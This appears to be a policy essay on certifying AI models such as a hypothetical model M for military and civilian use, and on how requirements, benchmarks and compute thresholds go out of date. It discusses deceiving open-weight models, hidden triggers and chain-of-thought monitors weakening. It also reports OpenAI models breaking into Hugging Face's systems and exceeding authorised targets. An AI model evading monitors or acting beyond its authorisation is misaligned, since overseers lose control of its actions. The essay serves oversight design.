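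### Open models in the armed forces

A supplier cannot withdraw an open model. Dahlgren adds that the Pentagon could run one in an isolated environment without certifying the company that trained it, whereas for a closed model it might have to certify both the developer and the company that built the application. Other companies could also compete to maintain the system. He compares this with the US Army's purchase of a new assault aircraft, in which the army rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because the bid did not meet requirements on open design and technical data.

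If a military uses an open-weight model, an enemy can download the same weights and spend months looking for images or documents that fool it. Fine-tuning the model on secret data may help, but inputs that fool one model often fool closely related ones. The certification authority should therefore give its testers the weights when they try to fool an open-weight model. If the weights come from a rival country, the authority also has to look for hidden triggers, which researchers can't yet reliably rule out.

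### The Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

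Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public can't tell whether an AI model contributed to the mistake or whether people would have made it anyway.

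When NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials blamed outdated maps and databases. AI can make militaries repeat such mistakes faster. At a thousand targets in 24 hours, a single team would have about 86 seconds to check each one, while 20 teams working in parallel would have about 29 minutes. A certification authority would need to know how many people were checking targets before it could judge whether the pace was reckless.

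A certification basis could address outdated data fairly directly by requiring a dated confirmation of what each proposed target site is used for. Conventional software would block any target whose confirmation was older than, say, 30 days. The check has limits, since a recent photograph of a roof may not reveal a school underneath, and commanders in a fast war would press for waivers.

Over-reliance is harder to measure but may matter more. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are no longer military sites. Reviewers who investigate each target independently might catch 90 percent of the errors and miss two. If they trust the list and catch only 10 percent, they miss 18. A test of the model alone would give the same result in both cases, so the authority has to test the people and the software together, by planting errors in exercises and counting how many the reviewers find.

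A requirement can block a strike until a named officer overrides the warning in writing. This can't make the officer heed the warning, but it makes the warning harder to ignore and lets investigators see who overrode it. It works only if the certificate covers the whole targeting process, including the databases, because a requirement on the language model alone would be useless if the model had no part in the strike.

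### Independence and secrecy

Britain's Ministry of Defence set up a separate safety authority, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), in response to a 2006 crash. A Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The MAA is part of the ministry, but it answers to neither the squadrons that fly the aircraft nor the officials who buy them.

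An AI authority needs at least that much separation, with its own testers and budget. The budget is easy to cut. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a cut of about half the staff at the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, which reviews test plans for major autonomous weapons.

Secrecy weakens outside checks further. Some of it is justified, because an enemy could use a published list of a model's failures to deceive it. But most of the requirements can be public, as Directive 3000.09 is, and so can the number of waivers and accepted risks. Legislators and reviewers with security clearances should see the results. When an agency keeps using a company that has repeatedly breached the June memorandum's policies, the agency's head must already report the exception to the White House in writing within 30 days. Congress could require the same kind of report for each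 waived AI requirement.

Secrecy can also harm civilians who use the same model. If military testers find a phrase that makes M reveal passwords and keep it secret, a hospital that uses M may not know it has the same weakness. The civil agency should therefore have staff with security clearances who receive such findings and can order a repair without revealing the source. The US government already has a process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws that its agencies discover, and it could extend it to models.

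The developer should in turn send the armed forces every serious incident report from civilian use, because the armed forces can't learn about those failures from their own isolated network.

### Illustrative requirements for M

Suppose an army wants M for intelligence analysis. M would run on a classified network, read reports and satellite images, and draft assessments for analysts. It would not propose targets or control equipment. The army's certification authority could add these requirements to the common core.

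| Requirement | Test | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| M's claims have real sources | Checkers compare 1,000 claims in M's assessments with the documents it cites | The documents support at least 990 |
| Analysts can see when information is old | Testers plant 300 outdated records, and conventional software checks the dates | Every assessment that uses one carries a warning |
| M withstands deception | Testers with M's weights and six months to prepare use forged reports, altered images and hidden instructions. They try each technique on 100 cases | The most successful technique changes M's conclusion in at most 5 |
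| Analysts still notice errors | Two groups review the same material, one with M's help. Each group faces 600 planted errors | The group with M misses at most 5 percentage points more, at the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval |
| M answers legitimate questions | Analysts make 1,000 authorised requests, many about weapons | M wrongly refuses at most 5 |
| M stays in its role | Testers try to make M reach weapons, targeting systems or outside networks | They find no route, and M can read files but not change them |
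| The unit can work without M | An officer switches M off without notice during an exercise | M stops within one minute, and the analysts finish the work by other means |
| Someone outside the unit monitors M | The authority plants 50 cases of misuse or serious error in the logs | The monitoring team finds at least 45 within 24 hours |
| A named officer accepts any remaining risk | The officer signs a statement for each requirement that M does not fully meet | The acceptance expires after six months, and the authority can overrule it |

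If M passed the test on old information without a miss, its true failure rate could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, about five of every 500 outdated records a day could get through without a warning, so analysts would still need to check a record's date before relying on it for anything important.

The comparison between analysts is the best available test for over-reliance. If both groups catch about 90 percent of the errors, a harmless M has roughly an 80 percent chance of passing with 600 errors per group. The army would need more errors if a few careless analysts accounted for most of the misses.

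M would probably struggle most with deception. A good forgery may also fool experienced analysts. If so, the MAA's comparison, which would require M to do at least as well as those analysts, would be fairer than a fixed limit. M's skill with software creates a separate danger on a network that holds secrets, so the table does not allow it to change files.

The army would also have to watch for changes in how M is used. Planners might start copying M's assessments into target lists because the assessments are quick and usually right. The army would then be using M to help select targets, even though nobody had changed the software. The deployment card should forbid this use without a new approval, and the logs should record which assessments reach the planning staff.

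## Why requirements go out of date, and what happens to models already approved

Every requirement proposed for M relies on the tests, measurements and assumptions of a particular year. *Certified Safe* warned in 2024 that specific conditions would probably not stay relevant, because the AI industry changes so much every few years. Since then, popular tests have become too easy, capable models have fallen below compute thresholds, one important kind of safety evidence has weakened, and models have gained abilities that no early list covered. An agency would have to deal with these changes while models it approved under older rules were still in use.

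### Tests that become too easy

In 22 months, AI models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, to solving almost all of it. When Epoch AI released the problems in November 2024, the best models solved under 2 percent. In December, OpenAI announced a score of about 25 percent for its model o3, although Epoch AI got only about 10 percent when it tested the public version the following April. By September 2026, models had reached 94 percent, according to the writer Benjamin Todd.

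Epoch AI had added a harder group of problems, Tier 4, in 2025, but it remained a useful test for little more than a year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces the model of that name, gives a Tier 4 score of 98 percent. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that AI systems had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once by 12 September. Researchers call such a test saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to show which model is better.

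Tests that matter more to a safety agency are saturating too. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing research results, where AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. It also cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. An agency that had set a limit of 40 hours could not have enforced it with METR's existing tasks.

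When a test saturates, every applicant passes if the requirement is a minimum score on a safety test, and fails if it is a maximum score on a test of dangerous abilities. In the second case, the agency also can't tell a model slightly above the limit from one far above it.

Replacing a test with a much harder one may not help. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 mathematics problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent and the other four scored zero. But a model that could solve 4 percent of such problems would have about a 6 percent chance of scoring zero (0.96^68), so these results can't confirm that Astra is better than the others.

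An agency therefore needs tests at several levels of difficulty, and should start writing the next test when the best models pass about half of the current one. It could also use tasks without a maximum score, such as making a program run faster. METR (2026) recommends continuous scores over pass marks because it takes fewer attempts to detect differences between models with them.

Whether a test seems out of date also depends on how it is run. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports 62.7 percent on the benchmark's semi-private tasks using ARC Prize's standard software. The first score suggests that the test has become too easy to be useful, but the second suggests otherwise.

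### Compute thresholds that miss capable models

Salvador expected his threshold of 10^26 operations to become less useful as training grew more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, matching a model trained at the threshold will take about a sixth of the computation a year later.

| Years after the agency sets the threshold | Operations needed to match a 10^26 model |
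|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After about 15 months, a developer could match that model and stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 as well.

The later rows probably overstate the decline. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In its hypothetical example, a new design makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. A sixfold gain among the largest models may therefore correspond to a much smaller gain at 10^23 operations.

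Even so, a threshold of 10^26 operations is already too high to cover many leading models. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, thinks Anthropic's largest models probably used more. Under Salvador's scheme, models below the threshold would have needed approval only if the agency made an exception for them.

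If the agency lowered the threshold every year, it would soon be reviewing models that nobody worries about. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model, which came out in 2024 and can run on a laptop, took about 7 × 10^23 operations to train. That is already above the figure in the table's last row.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first and usually longest stage of training. He suggested that AI companies agree on limits to pretraining loss and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

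Kaplan welcomed the proposal but objected that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives his figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks. Companies also measure loss on different texts, so an agency would have to supply a common text.

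Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including the finished model's capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring. This combination is a better guide to danger, but tests of a finished model come too late to decide who needs permission to train one. An agency could keep a compute threshold for that decision and add a capability threshold that applies before deployment. The capability threshold would cover M, which falls below the compute threshold.

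### Evidence that stops supporting a claim

Many safety arguments for recent models depend on their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. If a model plans something harmful there, a monitor can read the plan and block it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called this kind of monitoring promising, but warned that it might be fragile and that developers' choices could destroy it.

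The warning now looks justified. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties are weakening faster than they expected.

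This kind of decay is easy to overlook because the requirement and the test can both stay the same. For example, a monitor that reads M's chain of thought might stop 95 of every 100 harmful attempts. If the developer then retrains M to work faster, M may write out less of its reasoning, and the monitor may stop only 60. Eight times as many attempts would then get through, even if M made no more of them.

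The original evidence about M remains valid until somebody retrains M, but a developer may be tempted to reuse the same argument for the next version. The agency should require each safety argument to list its assumptions, with a quick test for each. The argument for M assumes that the model can't carry out a harmful task without writing out its reasoning first. To test this, the developer could ask the new version to carry out such a task without writing anything down first. If it succeeds, the developer can't rely on a monitor that reads the chain of thought, and needs other evidence.

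### Abilities that no requirement covers

Salvador's 2024 example of a special condition was that a model browsing the internet should stay off pages closed to automated visitors. This already looks dated, because OpenAI now advertises that Astra can fill in a tax return, update a company's customer records, and install and test software. A model could avoid those pages and still submit a false tax return or delete the wrong records.

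The condition was sensible for software that mostly read web pages, but it wasn't written for software that acts on them. A broader requirement, such as "the model takes only actions that its user has authorised", would have lasted longer but been harder to test in 2024.

Developers often add a missing test only after something goes wrong. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its public safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and the newer Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but an agency would want to know how many attempts the test included and whether Astra recognised that it was being tested.

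### Which rules apply to an approved aircraft

An AI agency could fix the rules for a model at the application date, as the FAA does for aircraft, but the five years allowed for transport aircraft would be too long. If the computation needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, it would fall by a factor of nearly 8,000 in five years. Six to nine months would be long enough for many developers to train and test a model under one set of rules. A developer that needed longer could get an extension if it accepted a later version of the rules, as in aviation.

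Once the FAA has approved an aircraft, newer design standards generally don't apply to it. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires owners to inspect or repair every affected aircraft. It can also require airlines to add equipment to older aircraft, but this can take years. A fuel tank explosion destroyed a Boeing 747 near New York in 1996 and killed 230 people. In 2008, the FAA ordered airlines to fit existing airliners with equipment to protect against such explosions.

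Manufacturers also change approved designs, and part 21 of the federal aviation rules determines which requirements the new version must meet. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate. Otherwise it can apply to amend the old one. The changed aircraft must then meet the rules in force on the date of that application, with three main exceptions. The manufacturer can use older rules:

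- if the change is not "significant";
- for parts of the aircraft that the change doesn't affect;
- where the newer rules would add little safety or would be impractical.

A change counts as significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or its principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold.

### The cost of keeping old approvals: the 737 MAX

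The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to the same certificate. The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

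Boeing obtained an exemption from newer rules on crew alerts in 2014 under the exception for impractical requirements. Boeing estimated that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion. In 2019, an international panel of regulators that reviewed the certification recommended that officials judge every change by its effect on the whole aircraft.

The MAX shows how a manufacturer can keep using old requirements by presenting a series of changes as modest. This also saves it money, because a new certificate costs more and pilots may need more training. But the accidents don't prove that amending old certificates is a mistake. Boeing concealed information about MCAS, which it could also have done with a new certificate, and a design with decades of service has a safety record that a new design lacks.

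### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a method that suits software better. Since 2022, the law has explicitly allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers of devices that use AI to describe the specific changes they intend to make. It also asks them to set out how they will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each update, and to assess the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

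For example, a company that sells software for detecting strokes in brain scans might get approval for a plan to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner, provided that the software still finds at least 90 percent of strokes in a sealed set of test images. The company could not use the plan to make the software detect tumours, because a plan cannot change what the device is for. Significant changes outside the plan need a new application.

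The FDA's approach depends on a device having a narrow purpose. M's developer sells it for almost any use, so "no change of purpose" would be a very weak limit. A plan for M would instead have to limit its capabilities, the tools it can use and how often its safeguards may fail.

### Three changes to an approved model

Aviation's exception for unaffected parts doesn't work when a developer retrains a model. Replacing an aircraft's seats doesn't affect its engines, but fine-tuning alters parameters that the model uses for many tasks. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. About 20 percent of the altered model's answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code were harmful. The agency should therefore repeat some tests from every part of the certification basis after any retraining.

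*Certified Safe* would generally let the model stay in service during such tests. That makes sense for repairs, since a pause would leave users with no service or the faulty version. A change control plan could cover routine repairs, such as training M to resist a new jailbreak.

The plan should compare each update with the version that the agency originally approved. If it compared each update only with the previous one and let the rate of harmful answers rise by 0.2 percentage points each time, ten updates could raise that rate from 1 percent to 3 percent. The marginal-risk test for open models has a similar weakness, because its baseline moves with each release.

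New tools can make a model more capable without changing its weights. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave the same ten problems to GPT-6 Astra alone and to ProofCouncil, an academic team's software that uses Astra as its base model. Astra alone solved seven for $36, and ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. Ten problems are too few to measure the gain precisely, but they illustrate why a fingerprint of the weights is not enough. M's fingerprint would still match its certificate after someone had built much better software around the model.

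The deployment card should therefore list the kinds of tool M may use and how much computation it may use per task. The developer could add a calendar or a calculator under the plan. Tools that let M make payments, control laboratory equipment or direct hundreds of copies of itself should need a new approval, because the original tests didn't cover them.

**An unsuspected ability.** Researchers may also discover that M has had a dangerous ability all along. Neither aviation's rules on changed designs nor a change control plan would apply, because the developer hasn't changed anything. The agency needs a counterpart to the airworthiness directive that lets it order a new safeguard, restrict access or suspend the model. Salvador's periodic tests would help the agency find such problems.

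If the agency adds a requirement because some models can now run a certain kind of attack, it should test whether the models it has already approved can run it too. A model that can't run the attack can keep its approval. If a model can, its developer should have to meet the new requirement by a deadline that depends on how serious the threat is.

Salvador's certificates need no regular renewal. That works for most hosted services, where newer models soon replace older ones. It is riskier for an army or a hospital that builds a system around one model and keeps it for years while attackers improve. For those users, an approval that expires after two years would force somebody to look at the model again.

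### When to reopen an approval

The right triggers depend on what could go wrong in each deployment mode and on who can still intervene.

| Deployment mode | Changes an agreed plan can cover | Changes that should reopen the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Filter updates and retraining against jailbreaks, if M stays within the approved limits | M exceeds the capabilities the agency tested, gains tools that can cause new kinds of harm, or has a severe jailbreak that the developer does not fix by the deadline |
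| Internal use | Software repairs, and more copies of M up to a fixed number | M gets access to weights or training systems, starts to build its successor, or evades monitors more often than the approval allows |
| Military use | New reference documents, and repairs that the authority has tested on a separate network | M gets a new role such as proposing targets, the army retrains it on new kinds of data, or an enemy finds a deception that beats the pass mark |
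| Open-weight release | None: each new set of weights needs its own approval | None that would affect copies people already have |

The list of triggers for reopening an approval should be fairly short. If it included every small change, developers would put off repairs or combine many into one large update that is harder to check. The agency could let urgent safety repairs take effect immediately and test them afterwards, as long as the developer keeps the previous version ready to restore.

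Reopening the approval of an open release would achieve little, because nobody can pause or replace the downloaded copies while the agency repeats its tests. Other people can also fine-tune M or build better tools around it without telling anyone, so changes that would trigger a review in the other modes happen without the agency's knowledge.

The agency should keep testing M anyway. If it finds that new tools have made M dangerous, it can warn the people who defend the systems at risk and reopen the approvals of domestic companies that offer M as a hosted service. It can also use the increase in M's test scores since release to set a wider safety margin for the next open model. If M's score on a hacking test rose by 20 points in two years, a margin of 10 points was too small.

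## Whether standard requirements can keep pace with model development

An agency that keeps testing approved models will often find that a requirement needs changing, but developers may release several more models before the agency can change it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Opus 4.1 on 5 August, Opus 4.5 on 24 November and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, with gaps of 75, 111 and 73 days. Fable 5 followed on 9 June and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Those two gaps were longer, but Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, during the first, and released Fable 5.1 during the second.

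Official standards take years:

| Standard or rule | Work began | Progress | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standards for high-risk AI | May 2023, when the European Commission requested them | Due in April 2025. The first draft reached public consultation in October 2025 | 29 months to a first public draft |
| ARP6983/ED-324, aviation's standard for machine learning | 2019 | Still a draft in mid-2025 | About six years without a final text |
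| New US rules for small aircraft | November 2013, when Congress ordered them | In force from August 2017 | 45 months |

Harmonised standards spell out how to meet the general requirements of the EU AI Act, and the law presumes that a company following them complies. The standards for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are late. These standards don't directly concern frontier models. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, largely because the standards were not ready.

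Most requirements don't need to change with every model, so slow rulemaking is a smaller problem than it may seem. A company that releases a model every three months would release 15 in the time the US government took to rewrite its small-aircraft rules, but a rule against letting anyone steal the weights would have made as much sense for GPT-2 as it does for Fable 5.2. Of the eight core requirements for M, the five on fingerprints, documentation, disclosure of software flaws, incident reports and notice of changes could probably stand for years. The three on capabilities, hidden triggers and theft depend on methods that testers and attackers keep improving, so an agency mainly needs a quick way to update tests and pass marks.

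### Whether more staff would solve it

Salvador regards the number of requirements and the need to revise them as resource problems, since the FAA already manages thousands. He is more worried about threats that nobody has thought to list. One of the three urgent recommendations in *Certified Safe* is that policymakers begin specifying the conditions for deployment, well before any approval law needs them.

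The history of drug regulation suggests that regulators can work faster with more resources. The FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Much of the improvement followed a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers with the money and commit to deadlines.

Deadlines can also make reviews worse. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed the analysis. Congress has sometimes given regulators more time. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects.

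An AI agency's workload would be manageable. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year and seek approval for two deployment modes each time. If each of the 40 reviews takes 20 people six weeks, the agency needs about 100 full-time testers. A government can afford that, although it would have to compete with AI companies to recruit them.

But the FDA got faster at judging drugs by fairly settled criteria, while an AI agency would still be working out its criteria. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell doubt that approval regulation, applied in a simple way, would suit frontier models. They point out that the product is hard to define when many companies modify and build on a model, and that nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of the harms. They suggest that governments first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing. In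 *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues also doubt that regulators could yet say what a model must do to earn a licence.

These doubts are stronger for some requirements than for others. An agency can write a usable limit on hacking ability today, because testers can give a model real software and count the working attacks. Nobody knows what testers should count to measure a gradual loss of human control over AI research, so an agency can't write a usable limit on that. More staff would help with the hacking limit almost immediately, but they would have to do research that might fail before they could write one for loss of control.

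### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start regulating before the criteria are ready, by requiring developers to follow high-level principles while regulators closely oversee how developers apply them. Regulators can replace the principles with specific rules as knowledge grows.

"Protect the weights from theft" is a principle. The corresponding rule for M's internal use specifies how many attackers must fail to steal the weights, and how much money, time and access those attackers must have. The principle still applies when attackers find a new method, but the developer can't be sure in advance what the agency will accept. The developer and the agency both know what the rule requires, but it will be too weak if intelligence agencies become interested in M.

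In 2025, a rule might reasonably have required developers to monitor a model's chain of thought. By December 2026, such monitoring was becoming less dependable, so developers could have obeyed the rule and still missed harmful plans. A principle such as "the developer must be able to detect harmful plans before the model acts on them" would have lasted longer. But a developer could have argued that its weakened monitor still satisfied the principle, and an agency without its own experts might have believed it.

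An agency could therefore turn a principle into a rule once independent teams using the same test get similar results. It should also be able to return to the principle if the test stops working. While a principle applies, officials must judge each developer's argument on its merits. This requires better staff than enforcing rules does, and may be the hardest part for a new agency.

### Six ways to change requirements faster

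Regulators have several ways to update requirements without passing a new law each time.

| Method | Who can change the text | How fast | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals in regulations, with separate tests | A standards committee, if the agency accepts the change | Months, once the goals are in force | Some independence, because manufacturers' staff help write the tests |
| Special conditions | The agency, for one product | Months, if there are only a few | Certainty, because applicants learn of them late |
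| Guidance circulars | The agency | Weeks or months | Legal force |
| The EU's Code of Practice | Outside experts and the Commission | Just over nine months for the first version | Power over companies that don't sign |
| Private verifiers | Each verifier, within the terms of its licence | Possibly weeks | Independence, and consistency between verifiers |
| Company-written frameworks | The company | Immediately | Most of the independence |

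A regulation can set a goal and leave the tests to separate standards. The FAA's old rules for small aeroplanes required a stall warning to begin at least 5 knots above the speed at which the wings lose lift. The rules that took effect in 2017 instead require a "clear and distinctive" warning with enough margin to prevent an accidental stall. The details moved into standards written by ASTM International, a private body whose committees include manufacturers, and the FAA decides which standards to accept as means of compliance.

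This change was slow to set up. Congress wanted the new rules by December 2015, but the FAA finished them a year late and accepted the first ASTM standards only in 2018. Since then, the FAA has been able to accept a revised standard by publishing a notice, without rewriting the regulation.

An AI agency could do the same with M's open-weight requirement on hacking. The regulation would prohibit publishing weights that let attackers reliably break into well-maintained software, and a separate document would contain the 100 test tasks and the pass mark of 10. The agency could then replace the tasks every few months.

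The agency would have to be careful when replacing a test, because the change can alter the policy. Suppose a model may solve at most 10 tasks, and the agency introduces 100 harder ones. If a model that solves 10 of the new tasks would have solved 30 of the old ones, keeping the limit at 10 greatly relaxes the requirement without amending the regulation. The agency should run several older models on both sets of tasks and use the results to convert the limit, much as exam boards adjust the pass mark for a new paper. If it deliberately makes the limit stricter or looser, the public should have a chance to comment.

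**Special conditions.** The FAA normally publishes a special condition for comment first, but it can sometimes issue one immediately and take comments afterwards. Special conditions work well when most of a design is familiar, but the process can be very slow when almost everything is new. Joby Aviation applied in 2018 for a certificate for its electric air taxi, which takes off vertically and then flies on wings. The FAA proposed a special set of criteria for the aircraft in November 2022 and published the final version in March 2024, over five years after the application. The aircraft still had to pass the tests.

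If M were the only model that could find flaws experts had missed, a special condition would be the quickest way to deal with that ability. But a rival might release a similar model three months later, and the agency would have to write the condition again. The agency could commit to proposing a general requirement once it had imposed similar conditions on, say, three models.

Applicants may propose alternatives to the methods in the FAA's advisory circulars. An AI agency could use similar guidance to list the attack tools that testers should try on a model when it works as an agent, and update the list whenever researchers publish a better tool. The agency couldn't reject a model merely because its developer used a different method. But a small company might treat the guidance as compulsory, because arguing for an alternative could take months.

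### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU used a faster process for general-purpose models than for high-risk systems. Independent experts began drafting a Code of Practice for general-purpose models in September 2024, about a thousand participants commented, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. That was more than two months after the AI Act's deadline, but about three weeks before the requirements for these models took effect.

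The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer can follow it to show compliance with the AI Act until harmonised standards exist. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

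Experts wrote the code in about the time Anthropic takes to release three models, which suggests that official standards can sometimes keep up. They worked this quickly partly because they let each signatory write its own safety framework and decide what level of risk is acceptable, subject to the Commission's supervision. An agency adding a numerical limit for each deployment mode would probably need longer, because participants would argue about the numbers.

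The code also takes some account of deployment. Its security commitments don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. This marginal-risk test will exempt more models as open models improve.

### Private verifiers

Some American legislators want private organisations to keep the tests up to date. Policy Gradients, a newsletter on AI policy, traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They suggested that governments set objectives and licensed private regulators compete over how to achieve them.

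The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, calls these bodies independent verification organisations. To apply for a licence, each would give the Commerce Department a plan that describes its benchmarks and methods and how it will keep them up to date. The department would have to revoke the licence if technology made the methods obsolete. It would also have to revoke it if models the organisation had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had found the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

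Andrew Freedman argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that writing "the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work", but that a competitive market of accountable verifiers will. He heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says the government shouldn't simply run the tests itself "because the tests don't exist yet". That is a fair reason to let several organisations experiment, but not a reason to let them also decide whether a developer passes.

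Competition among verifiers could also reward leniency. Policy Gradients predicts that developers will avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, which would encourage verifiers to do good work. But developers may also avoid a verifier that is slow because it is thorough. The bill addresses this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a licence.

That threat may take a long time to work. Suppose a lenient verifier has two clients, each with a 2 percent annual chance of a serious incident, while a strict verifier's two clients each have a 0.5 percent chance. After five years, the lenient verifier has an 82 percent chance of a clean record and the strict one 95 percent, so customers and officials would have trouble telling them apart.

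The agency could reduce the problem by assigning verifiers to developers and occasionally having two of them test the same model without seeing each other's results. It could also run the tests itself. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* presents review by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, as the main alternative to private verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says government assessment could be faster and more independent because there are roughly five frontier developers. It warns that such review would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

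A reasonable division of labour would be for private organisations to invent tests and for the government to choose which ones count towards certification and who runs them. Verifiers could still earn money by developing better methods, but not by approving more models.

### Frameworks that companies write

California's SB 53 leaves most of the detail to the companies. Each large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from the senator's office, connects the law to an expert group's principle of "trust, but verify". The developer must review its framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with its reasons. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

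The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks.

This method lets requirements change faster than any other, because a company can rewrite its framework on the day it discovers a new danger. The company can also weaken the framework just as quickly. Suppose M's developer has promised to offer M's full hacking abilities only to vetted customers, and a rival then releases a similar model to everyone. The developer could change its framework, publicly cite the rival's release as the reason and open M to the public. A state with a law like SB 53 could punish the developer for breaking its promise or misleading people about it, but not for replacing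 the promise with a weaker one.

Published frameworks are still useful for writing a certification basis. After a few years, an agency could compare what different companies promised with what went wrong, and turn the promises that worked into requirements.

### What a delay costs

Faster rule-making doesn't help developers much if reviews are slow. A delay hurts an AI company proportionally more than an aircraft maker because models have short commercial lives. If a model is its developer's best product for 120 days, a 30-day review could take up a quarter of that time, while a one-year delay to an airliner that sells for 25 years takes up 4 percent.

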